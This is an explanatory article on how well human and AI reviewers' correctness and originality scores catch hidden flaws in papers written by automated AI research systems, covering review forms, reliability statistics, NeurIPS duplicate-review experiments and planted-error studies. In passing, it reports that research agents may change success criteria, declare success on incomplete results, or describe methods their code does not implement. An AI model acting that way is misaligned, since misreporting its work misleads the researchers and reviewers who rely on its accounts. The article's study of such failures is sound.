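# Human Review of AI-Generated Research: What Correctness and Originality Scores Reveal about Hidden Flaws

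## What reviewers are asked to judge

An AI research system is software built on language models that carries out several stages of research, from choosing an idea to writing the paper. Some now write papers faster than people can read them carefully. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system of the same name finished 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

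Decisions about which of these papers to believe, build on or publish usually rely on the method scientific conferences already use, in which human reviewers read and score the work. A correctness score, usually called soundness on review forms, is a reviewer's rating of whether the method and evidence support the claims. An originality score, usually called novelty, is a reviewer's rating of how new the contribution is. A paper with high scores on both can still have flaws in places the reviewer never checked.

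### From idea to paper

Each stage of automated research produces artifacts that a person can inspect. FARS has four stages, each with its own agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools and acting on what they return. During ideation, agents search open-access papers and public code, draft proposals, criticise the drafts, and accept or reject them. The resulting proposal contains one hypothesis, the reasons for it, related work, an experimental design and criteria for success. A person who reads it can judge whether the idea looks interesting and feasible, and whether it is new, but the proposal contains no results yet.

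Planning turns the proposal into a list of tasks with ordered steps. Software set-up comes first, followed by baselines (the existing methods with which the new one is compared), the main experiments, a check on whether the evidence justifies continuing, and further analysis. An experienced reader of the plan can spot an unfair comparison before anyone pays for the computing time.

The experiment stage leaves much more: code, run logs, raw outputs and results. Tang and colleagues expect problems here because an agent with a long plan may add unrequested experiments, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. The same agent runs the experiment and reports on it, so outsiders struggle to detect these deviations afterwards. FARS therefore uses a separate program to assign tasks one at a time, a second agent to review each execution plan, and fixed checks on whether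 the outputs are complete.

In the writing stage, one agent works out which claims the stored results support and links each claim to its experiment, and another drafts the manuscript. A conference reviewer normally reads the manuscript and knows about the earlier work only from its description there.

FARS ran all four stages without human intervention and kept its proposals, code and logs in a public repository. *CODESCIENTIST* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) involved people at five points, from choosing source papers to validating results. A paper-only review relies on the manuscript alone. In an artifact-based review, the reviewer checks the paper's claims against code, logs and raw outputs. A code audit is a close reading of the code and logs to check those claims.

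### A real review form

Tang and colleagues modelled their review form for FARS papers on that of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. According to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), three to five reviewers typically read each submission, list its strengths and weaknesses, write questions, and fill in five numbers. For the 2026 conference, the five numbers were as follows.

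| Field | Scale | What the reviewer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 | The whole paper, from strong reject (0) to strong accept (10), with the acceptance threshold at 6 |
| Soundness | 1 to 4 | Whether methods and evidence support the central claims |
| Presentation | 1 to 4 | How clearly the paper sets out its work |
| Contribution | 1 to 4 | Importance, originality and value to other researchers |
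| Confidence | 1 to 5 | The reviewer's own certainty |

The form has no separate score for originality. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026), which compares human reviews with machine-written ones, reproduces the form's wording, which treats originality as one part of contribution. A 3 for contribution can therefore mean a new idea on a minor question or a routine idea on an important one, and anyone who wants to know what the reviewer thought of the novelty has to read the written comments. Other conferences separate the two. Reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assess originality apart from significance, soundness and presentation, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of reviewing there. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, had its 2026 reviewers rate soundness, significance and novelty and justify each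 rating.

Most overall scores fall near the middle of the scale. In the sample that Żurawicki and colleagues drew from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, 5s and 6s made up just over half of the human ratings, while 1s, 2s, 9s and 10s together made up less than 3 per cent. Because the threshold is 6, the difference between a paper that passes and one that fails is often a single point.

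The evidence that a reviewer's confidence score indicates the quality of the review is weak. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experimental study in which Shah found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews, measured by criteria such as the absence of false claims.

### Correct in what sense, and new to whom?

ICLR asks its reviewers to answer four questions before they recommend acceptance or rejection: what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the paper supports its claims, and whether it adds new knowledge of value to the community. Judging support for the claims includes deciding whether the results are correct. "Correct" can mean several things, which an invented example helps to separate.

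Suppose that a research system writes a paper about an agent that plays text-based adventure games. According to the paper, the agent records every room and object in a memory and consults it before each move. The agent finishes 60 per cent of its games, and a baseline without a memory finishes 45 per cent. The paper includes a diagram of the memory, a plausible account of why it helps and a test of statistical significance. But the code, which writes to the memory after every move, never reads it, and passes only the current room into the prompt for the next move. The agent finished more games because it had 50 moves per game and the baseline had 30, a difference the paper omits.

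The unread memory and the unequal settings are hidden defects, meaning flaws that undermine the result but are not visible in the text the reviewer has. The written argument is coherent and the conclusion follows from the numbers, so a careful reviewer who sees only the paper could fairly give it a 3 for soundness. The paper would fail a code audit, which treats "correct" as meaning that the code does what the text describes, but it would pass if "correct" means that the result replicates, because the extra moves are still in the settings and anyone who reruns the program will find the 15-point gap again.

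A program may also match its description line by line and still owe its result to luck, so that an effect seen over twenty games disappears over five hundred. Reviewers would have to run more games to find this out, because the code alone wouldn't show it. When a study reports that reviewers found a paper correct, what that means depends largely on whether they could check the code against its description, repeat the experiment with more runs, or both.

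Review forms only partly settle what reviewers are asked to judge. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reproduces a soundness scale in the style of computational-linguistics conferences, on which a 3 means sufficient support for the major claims and a 4 means sufficient support for all of them. Both scores concern the support as the paper presents it. In 2025, ICML went a little further and required reviewers to state whether they had checked any proofs or experimental designs, and which ones, so readers of those reviews can at least tell how far the checking went.

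The claims in one paper can also differ widely in how well they are supported. In *Review the Code, Not the Story*, Chen (2026) describes a hypothetical submission about a network traffic scheduler. The submitted code supports the claim that the scheduler reduces delays, but only on synthetic traffic. It partly supports a claim about throughput, because one of the baselines crashed at the highest packet loss rate. The submission contains no evidence that the scheduler works on real 5G networks. A reviewer who can give only one soundness score has to combine these three judgments into a single number.

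Originality has a similar ambiguity. A reviewer may call an idea new because it surprised them, or because they searched the literature and did not find it. Surprise depends on what the reviewer knows, so an idea that is standard in a neighbouring field can look fresh to a specialist. An idea that nobody has published can also look obvious. ICLR tells reviewers to look up related work, but for the 2026 conference authors did not have to compare their work with papers from the two months before the deadline, and reviewers could excuse them for missing work that had not been peer reviewed. These allowances are reasonable for authors, but they mean a paper can meet the standard even if its idea is already in the literature, which matters to someone who wants to know whether a machine has found anything new.

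Under the review standard for FARS papers, reviewers also check both kinds of newness for "spurious novelty", which includes established results presented as discoveries and claims of a gap in the literature that does not exist. A paper's own related-work section is poor evidence of novelty because the system that wrote the paper also wrote that section.

### Why the code stays closed

Conference reviewers can look for hidden defects in the code, but the rules mostly don't require it. Under ICLR's guidelines for its 2027 conference, authors may upload source code as supplementary material, which reviewers are "encouraged, but not required" to examine. Reviewers don't have to read appendices either. Their workload also discourages these checks. ICLR received over 19,000 papers for its 2026 conference, and reviewers had about three weeks to write their reviews.

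Chen objects that reviewers judge claims from an account the authors control, when the decisive evidence is often in the code. The paper may not show how the authors chose random seeds, tuned baselines and handled errors, or which runs failed. Some venues inspect artifacts and award badges to those that pass, but Chen notes that they often do this after accepting the paper, and that many conferences lack the people to do it.

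Human science has tolerated closed code partly because reviewers trust authors. Jansen and colleagues suggest that reviewers skip the code because reading it is laborious and because they assume the authors are skilled, trained and making a good-faith effort. A researcher who writes that an agent consults its memory has normally built that memory, watched it fail and repaired it. Some of that experience backs the claim, as does the researcher's reputation. Human work can still contain error or fraud, but this backing gives a reviewer some reason to believe that the described experiment took place.

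That reason is weaker for generated papers. A language model can write the description from the plan even if the program did not follow it, and fluent prose does not show that anyone understood the experiment. Jansen and colleagues found a real case similar to the invented one above, in which an agent built a graph and then chose its actions at random. They found such faults hard to catch because much of the described mechanism is often present, and the faulty code may be only a line or two in a long program.

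Tang and colleagues dropped the presumption of good faith from their review standard. Their reviewers had access to code, logs and raw outputs and had to look for eight kinds of integrity failure, including references to papers that do not exist, reported numbers that match no log, and method descriptions that do not match the code. Conferences have been more cautious. ICLR warned in its 2026 policy that language models hallucinate facts and make incorrect assertions, and it required authors to disclose any use of them. Reviewers can use these disclosures to decide which papers might warrant suspicion, but they still have to read the code to check them.

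### Advice to an author, or a choice among candidates

Peer review gives authors advice and selects papers. ICLR's guide partly separates these jobs by asking reviewers to give a recommendation with reasons, and then to add suggestions for improvement that need not count towards the decision. Feedback can be useful even when the score is wrong, because the author knows the work and can use good comments and discard mistaken ones.

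Errors in a score matter more when it is used as a selection signal, a number used to decide which candidates to keep, fund, run or publish. The person who relies on it may never read the comments. ICLR accepted a little over 30 per cent of submissions in 2024 and 2025, and small changes in scores changed the ranking of papers. Kargaran and colleagues compared the rankings before and after authors replied to their reviews and found that nearly 20 per cent of the papers in the top 30 per cent had dropped out of it. AI research systems can produce far more candidates than anyone means to keep. CodeScientist generated about 2,000 ideas, and an expert picked 50 to run from a sample of them.

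Whether a score is fit for this use depends partly on its reliability, or how closely independent reviewers of the same item agree. Żurawicki and colleagues measured agreement between human ratings with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They obtained 0.34 for ICLR and 0.24 for NeurIPS. Reliability does not guarantee validity, which is how well a score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong, as they would be if four of them all gave the paper about the game-playing agent a 3 for soundness.

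The meaning of a high score also depends on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are sound. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are sound. If reviewers accept twenty papers and twelve hold up, precision is 60 per cent. Someone choosing among machine-written papers needs to know something close to precision, namely how likely a high-scoring paper is to be sound and new. Many studies instead report how likely good work is to get a high score. If few candidates are good, that figure can be excellent even when most accepted papers are bad.

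## How noise and base rates limit a score

Suppose an AI research system has written 100 papers, 30 of them sound. Reviewers pass 27 of the sound papers (90 per cent) and 35 of the flawed ones (50 per cent). Only 27 of the 62 papers that pass are sound, so precision is 44 per cent.

Precision depends on the base rate (b), the share of sound papers that pass (s) and the share of flawed papers that pass (f):

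precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

With the same reviewers, precision would be 73 per cent if 60 of the 100 papers were sound, and 17 per cent if only 10 were. A review process can therefore work acceptably on one set of papers and badly on another, even if the reviewers are equally careful with both.

A second check can remove many of the flawed papers that pass the first. Suppose an auditor reads the code behind the 62 papers, rejects 28 of the 35 flawed ones and mistakenly rejects 3 of the 27 sound ones. That leaves 24 sound papers and 7 flawed ones, so precision rises to 77 per cent. However, the two rounds together have rejected six of the original 30 sound papers.

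The gain depends on the auditor catching what the reviewers missed. Suppose a second panel reads the same manuscripts in place of the auditor and passes sound and flawed papers at the same rates as the first. If the two panels' mistakes are unrelated, precision reaches about 58 per cent. If the same flawed papers mislead both panels, all 35 pass again and precision does not rise.

### The ceiling on validity

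Calculating precision requires finding out which papers are sound, which takes a lot of work. Agreement between reviewers is much easier to measure, and it limits how valid a score can be.

Classical test theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and an error. For a paper, the true score is the average it would get from all eligible reviewers, and the error is the difference between its actual score and that average. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. If two committees score the same papers with independent and equally large errors, the correlation between their scores estimates reliability.

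Validity, taken here as the correlation between the score and the paper's actual quality, then has an upper bound:

validity ≤ √reliability

Random error is unrelated to quality, so validity equals the correlation between true scores and quality, multiplied by the square root of reliability. That correlation cannot exceed 1, so validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. The square root appears because reliability is measured between two committees' noisy scores, while validity involves only one noisy score, compared with actual quality.

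If two committees' scores correlate at 0.58, the validity of either committee's scores (their correlation with paper quality) is at most about 0.76. Validity would be that high only if the average score of all eligible reviewers ranked the papers perfectly. If that average correlated with quality at 0.5, validity would be 0.38.

Adding reviewers raises the ceiling. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviewers, where r is the correlation between two single reviewers:

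reliability of the average = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the scores of k reviewers leaves the true score unchanged, because all reviewers share it, and divides the variance of their independent errors by k. If reviewers' scores correlate at 0.3, the average of three has a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56, which raises the maximum validity from 0.55 for a single reviewer to 0.75. Reliability would be 0.72 with six reviewers and 0.81 with ten. Reaching 0.9 would take 21 reviewers per paper, more than conferences can supply.

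### What averaging leaves in place

The formula applies to errors that differ from one reviewer to the next. Averaging cannot remove an error that all reviewers share. Twenty reviewers who see only the manuscript would miss that the game-playing agent's memory was never read, just as three would.

Suppose reviewers again correlate at 0.3, but only half of their shared variance comes from soundness, and the other half comes from polished writing, which is unrelated to soundness. One reviewer's score then correlates with soundness at 0.39, and the average of three reviewers at 0.53. As more reviewers are added, the reliability of the average approaches 1, but its correlation with soundness never exceeds 0.71. Readers can't detect this limit from the scores alone, because agreement about polish raises the correlation between reviewers in the same way as agreement about soundness.

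Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, see some merit in inconsistent errors, because a mistake that every committee makes, such as judging papers by their number of references, will shut out the same kind of paper every time.

This concern is a practical one when language models act as reviewers. *APRES* (2026), which presents a system for revising and evaluating papers, reports that committees of language models disagreed less than the human committees at NeurIPS had. Some of the comparisons were between two runs of the same model. Such runs share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so low disagreement between them is weak evidence of good judgment.

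Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, express the expected squared error of a committee's average score as the score's variance plus the square of its bias. A shared checklist lowers the variance by directing all reviewers to the same points, but it may push all their scores in one direction. It reduces the error only if the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises.

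Because nobody can observe a paper's true quality, Liu and colleagues measure error against the average judgment of all eligible reviewers working without a checklist. In their study with 20 human participants, a checklist cut the squared error of a paper ranking from 0.48 to 0.22, relative to the NeurIPS 2021 order. This is good evidence that a checklist can bring a few reviewers closer to a conference's verdict. But missing a defect that the whole conference would also miss doesn't count as an error on this measure.

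### Picking the best of many

Noise does more harm when someone picks a single winner from a large pool. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, scores and quality both follow a normal distribution, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.3. The highest of the 100 scores is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A paper's expected quality is its score multiplied by the correlation, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The top-scored paper's expected quality is therefore only about 0.75 standard deviations above average.

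The rest of its lead is luck. A paper that scores highest among 100 usually has some merit and had generous reviewers, and there is roughly a one in five chance that it is worse than the average paper. The paper with the most merit has an expected score only 0.75 standard deviations above the mean, so a weaker paper will often outscore it.

| Number of candidates | Average top score | Expected quality of the top-scored paper, correlation 0.3 | Expected quality, correlation 0.6 |
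|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.94 |

If review scores have a correlation of 0.3 with paper quality, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the expected quality of the top-scoring paper by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Doubling the correlation while keeping 100 candidates raises it by 0.75. A developer who can easily generate papers but has weak reviewers would therefore usually gain more from better reviewing than from more papers.

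### The same papers before two committees

NeurIPS has twice measured the noise in its review process by sending the same papers to two committees. In 2014 the programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random. They divided the reviewers into two groups at random, and split the area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, by hand so that both groups had the expertise they needed. Each group then ran the whole process independently, including the authors' replies.

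In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report repeating the experiment in 2021, when the conference received 9,122 submissions. They duplicated a random 10 per cent of the submissions, assigned each of these twice the usual number of reviewers and split the reviewers at random between the two copies. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. The submitting authors found out just before the reviews appeared and had to answer each set separately.

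| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with different decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.586 |

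The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run its review again. The correlations imply that validity was at most 0.74 in 2014 and 0.77 in 2021. In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated almost as well before discussion (0.575) as after it, so discussion did little to increase their agreement.

Many of the split decisions were close calls. Area chairs in 2021 could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a step. If such near misses count as agreement, disagreement falls from 23 per cent to 16 per cent. Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which the committees had split, and received feedback on 99 of them. In 48 per cent of the responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45 per cent the respondent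 stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 per cent they thought the other committee had been right.

More worryingly, some splits occurred because one committee found an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or closely similar earlier work that the other committee missed, even though ordinary review could uncover these problems. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

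The two committees in 2021 agreed least about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for oral or spotlight presentations, the conference's marks of distinction, and only three papers were on both lists. If NeurIPS had accepted only papers chosen for these presentations, almost 89 per cent of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other, which is barely better than chance. Some disagreement of this kind is expected when noisy scores are used to pick a few top papers, but area chairs also considered whether a paper would interest a wide audience, which is partly a matter of taste.

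In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into defending the copy that seemed more likely to succeed, and for 50 papers they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues think this may have skewed the results. It may also explain why committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8 per cent of the others.

### How noisy is one reviewer?

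*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate a single reviewer's reliability from the committee-level correlation of 0.586. The estimate is about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers and 0.32 if it had three. Both values are close to the agreement of 0.24 to 0.34 that Żurawicki and colleagues found among human ratings.

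Cortes and Lawrence report a more favorable figure. They divide each score from 2014 into a part common to everyone who reviewed the paper (estimated variance 1.28), a part for the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper (1.27). After leniency is removed, about half of the remaining variance in a single score is common to all reviewers, which they consider consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees.

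The two numbers aren't directly comparable, however, because the first describes single reviews and the second describes averages of at least three. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.5, averages of three should correlate at 0.75, well above what the committees achieved. Discussion may explain some of the gap, because reviewers who read each other's comments tend to move closer together, and a statistical model can count this as a shared perception of quality. Huang raises the same problem with scores from ICLR. A simulation by Cortes and Lawrence, which used their figure of one half, also somewhat overestimated agreement. It predicted that a second committee would also accept about 63 per cent of accepted papers. The true figure was about 50 per cent, which was within the simulation's wide margin of error.

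Reviewers in 2014 also gave something close to an originality score, marking on a two-point scale whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions to have a major impact on part of the community. The committees' scores correlated at only 0.27, which would cap validity at about 0.52. The correlation may be low partly because a two-point scale loses information, but it doesn't support the idea that reviewers agree more readily about originality than about overall quality.

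Cortes and Lawrence also compared the overall scores with citations seven years later. They found essentially no correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a correlation of 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. The comparison is a poor test of whether high-scoring papers were sound, because citations measure influence rather than correctness, and the accepted papers cover only a narrow range of scores, which tends to weaken any correlation.

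Liu and colleagues examined the individual criticisms that reviewers made in 2021, rather than their scores. They used a language model to split the reviews of 298 duplicated papers into single claims and match claims that made the same point. Only 34.3 per cent of reviewers' claims had a counterpart from the other committee. They then estimated how many distinct issues further reviewers would eventually raise, with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species from those seen only once or twice. One reviewer raised about 6 per cent of this estimated total, and a committee of three or four raised 18 per cent. The estimate excludes issues that no reviewer in the pool would ever raise.

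For 101 of the papers, the model also checked whether the published version supported or refuted the criticisms. Criticisms made by both committees did no better on this check than those made by only one. This suggests that agreement is a poor sign that a criticism is correct. However, authors could revise their papers after the reviews, and they may well have been quicker to fix problems that both committees raised. A correct criticism would then look wrong when checked against the revised text. The sample also contained only accepted papers.

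Huang describes the 2014 and 2021 experiments as the only direct measurements of how often a new set of reviewers would change a decision. To estimate this rate without another experiment, Huang fitted a statistical model to the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, then simulated two committees for each paper that had received a decision. With the number of reviewers ICLR used each year, the simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of papers. Adding reviewers reduced disagreement modestly, from 30.3 per cent with two reviewers to 24.2 per cent with four in the 2025 simulation.

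Huang tested the model on the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. With four reviewers per committee, it predicted disagreement on 21.9 per cent of papers, but the actual figure, excluding withdrawn papers, was 26.6 per cent. The ICLR estimates may therefore be too low. Huang found no robust evidence that ICLR decisions had become more or less arbitrary over the nine years.

### Why generated papers may not fit the theory

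All these experiments concern conferences where people wrote most or all of the papers. The formulas apply to AI-generated papers only if certain assumptions hold, and there are reasons to doubt several of them.

The best-of-n calculation assumes that expected quality rises steadily with the score, as it does under a joint normal distribution. Hidden defects can break this pattern at the highest scores, where the selection is made. If test data leak into the training data, for example, a method can appear to produce a huge improvement. Suppose this happens in five of 100 papers and reviewers reward large improvements. The five defective papers may then take the first five places, even if scores and quality correlate positively across the other 95. In that case the top-scored paper is worthless, and the expected gain of 0.75 standard deviations is far too high.

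It is also doubtful that reviewers' errors are independent. Reviewers who read the same manuscript without its code lack the same evidence. Those who consult the same language model may pick up the same mistakes, which would make them agree more often and make the scores look more reliable without making them more accurate. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines for the evaluations and datasets track mention an experiment that year on how reviewers use language models and how this affects reviews. The papers are not independent either. A single fault in code that a research system reuses can spoil dozens of its papers, and reviewers who miss it in one will probably miss it in the rest.

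Reliability depends on the pool of papers as well as on the reviewers. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.3, true differences between papers make up 30 per cent of the variance in that reviewer's scores. In a new pool with half as much true variance, an equally noisy reviewer would have a reliability of only 0.18. Papers from one research system could easily be more alike than conference submissions, or they could vary more, with total failures next to competent work. The NeurIPS figures can't be used to tell which is true. Tang and colleagues had 282 reviews for 140 FARS papers, about two each. If single reviews had a reliability of 0.3 there too, the average of two would have a reliability of 0.46.

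Developers can also choose which papers reviewers see. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that a developer can submit many cheap papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. At NeurIPS in 2021, a randomly chosen paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance by the other. At that rate, a developer who submits ten papers of the kind that NeurIPS rejects has about an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

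Authors and reviewers may also adapt to each other over time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers who choose between careful assessment and signals of merit that take little effort to check. Easily produced papers add to reviewers' workload and make shortcuts more tempting, and those shortcuts make writing for acceptance more rewarding. Under some conditions the model has two stable outcomes, one with exploratory work and careful review, and the other with acceptance-oriented work and superficial review. Its numbers are illustrative, so it can't be used to estimate how close any real conference is to the second outcome. If a conference moved from one to the other, the validity of its scores would change, and earlier measurements of that validity would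 no longer apply.

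## Experiments with planted errors

In experiments with planted errors, researchers insert known mistakes into a manuscript, send it to reviewers, and count how many of the mistakes appear in the reviews. The count leaves out any errors the manuscript already had, but no other design gives an exact number of missed flaws. When two NeurIPS committees both accept a paper, for example, nobody knows how many flaws they both missed.

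### Medical referees

For *Who reviews the reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote up a fictitious drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to 262 referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors on average. Two in three did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

The referees' recommendations broadly matched how many of the major errors they had found. The 117 who recommended rejection had found 39 per cent of them, the 67 who asked for revisions had found 30 per cent, and the 15 who recommended acceptance had found 17 per cent. A third of the referees thus thought revision might fix a paper whose conclusions did not follow from its results.

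Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, tested whether anonymity affects the quality of peer review. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had accepted, and sent it to 420 referees. Some copies did not name the authors, and some referees had to sign their reports. The 221 who replied found two of the eight weaknesses on average, and none found more than five, as *The Peer Review Process* (2024) points out. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures changed the number of weaknesses found, but referees who did not know the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection.

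The largest of the three trials also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports on 607 referees who were to review the same three papers over several months. The papers were published accounts of randomised trials, and the researchers had added nine major and five minor errors to each. On average, referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on scholarly publishing, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors alongside the lowest average, so individual results varied widely and a referee who found only one major error was not unusual. Referees found biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns people to treatments, more often than any other error, but more than 60 per cent of those who did not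 reject a paper missed it.

After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group had no training. Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004) that the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors in the second paper and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 in the control group. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups' lead was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment for results on the first paper. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

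Training affected referees' verdicts for longer than it affected their ability to find errors. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76 per cent of the control group. On the third, the figures were 91 and 74 per cent, although the self-taught group no longer had a clear lead in finding errors. Training may have only made these referees harsher. The trial could not test this because all three papers deserved rejection, so even indiscriminate rejection would have produced correct verdicts. None of these trials included a sound paper, so their results cannot be used to calculate precision.

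The high rejection rates are also partly due to the number of errors in each paper. If a referee has a 29 per cent chance of finding each major error, independently of the others, that referee will find at least one of nine errors 95 per cent of the time. If the paper has only one error, three such referees would have a 64 per cent chance of finding it between them, or 27 per cent if it is a harder error that only one referee in ten notices. An AI-written paper with a single fatal error could therefore pass review much more easily than the *BMJ* test papers.

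The conditions were somewhat artificial because referees knew they were reviewing test papers. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some stopped looking once they had found enough to reject a paper. Others found the published originals, then either assumed the papers were good or searched harder for errors. Referees who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it, on average, than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), which may explain part of the rise in the later averages.

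### People looking for bugs in code

OpenAI ran a similar test on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to criticise answers. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code, mostly Python, that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors were also told to check that a model critic, which they could use, missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

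A second contractor then reviewed each example of altered code. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They think some people could outperform the models, but consider these contractors representative of the experienced contractors who worked on ChatGPT.

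The models raised more false alarms than people did, including trivial complaints and bugs that did not exist. In another condition, contractors started from a critique by CriticGPT. They often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They were about as comprehensive as the model's and made fewer false claims.

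McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. People re-examined the answers in which the model reported a problem, and in 24 per cent of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received similarly poor ratings. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the first percentage covers only answers it had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, both methods would have found serious problems in about 6 per cent of all the answers.

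An AI assistant can also narrow a reviewer's search. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing 48 planted issues. Most of the programs came from public code collections, and most of the issues concerned structure or documentation rather than wrong behaviour. Developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review written by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted issue and was presented as automatic.

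Developers kept 89 per cent of the issues GPT-4 raised and concentrated on the parts of the code it had flagged. They reported more low-severity issues than developers working alone, but no more high-severity ones, and were no faster or more confident. Even a complete list of the planted issues saved no time, because developers still had to interpret each comment and check it against the code.

People may also read code differently if they think a model wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. Humans wrote the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as written by a language model. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, up to 60 per cent longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements,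 which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. In interviews, 20 of the 32 said they used the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but they did not count how many each participant found. The extra attention may have helped participants find faults. Their paper cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which people who spent longer looking at faulty code tended to find more bugs. Of these three experiments, only OpenAI's measured how well people find planted bugs in code that a model wrote. Its code examples were short and fit in a single file, unlike the long programs in which Jansen and colleagues found faults.

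### AI reviewers on the same test

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, later gave AI reviewers much the same test as the medical referees. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose language models and two commercial reviewing services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. The errors ranged from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. The first set was too easy to find, so Litvak made the errors subtler, sometimes by deleting information a careful reader would expect, such as how a study calculated its main measure. A language model then judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. The table shows six of the eleven systems Litvak lists.

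| System | Planted errors caught, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, all the systems caught 93 errors, because they tended to miss different ones. Running the same general-purpose model three times caught no more errors than running it once, perhaps because repeated runs share the same blind spots.

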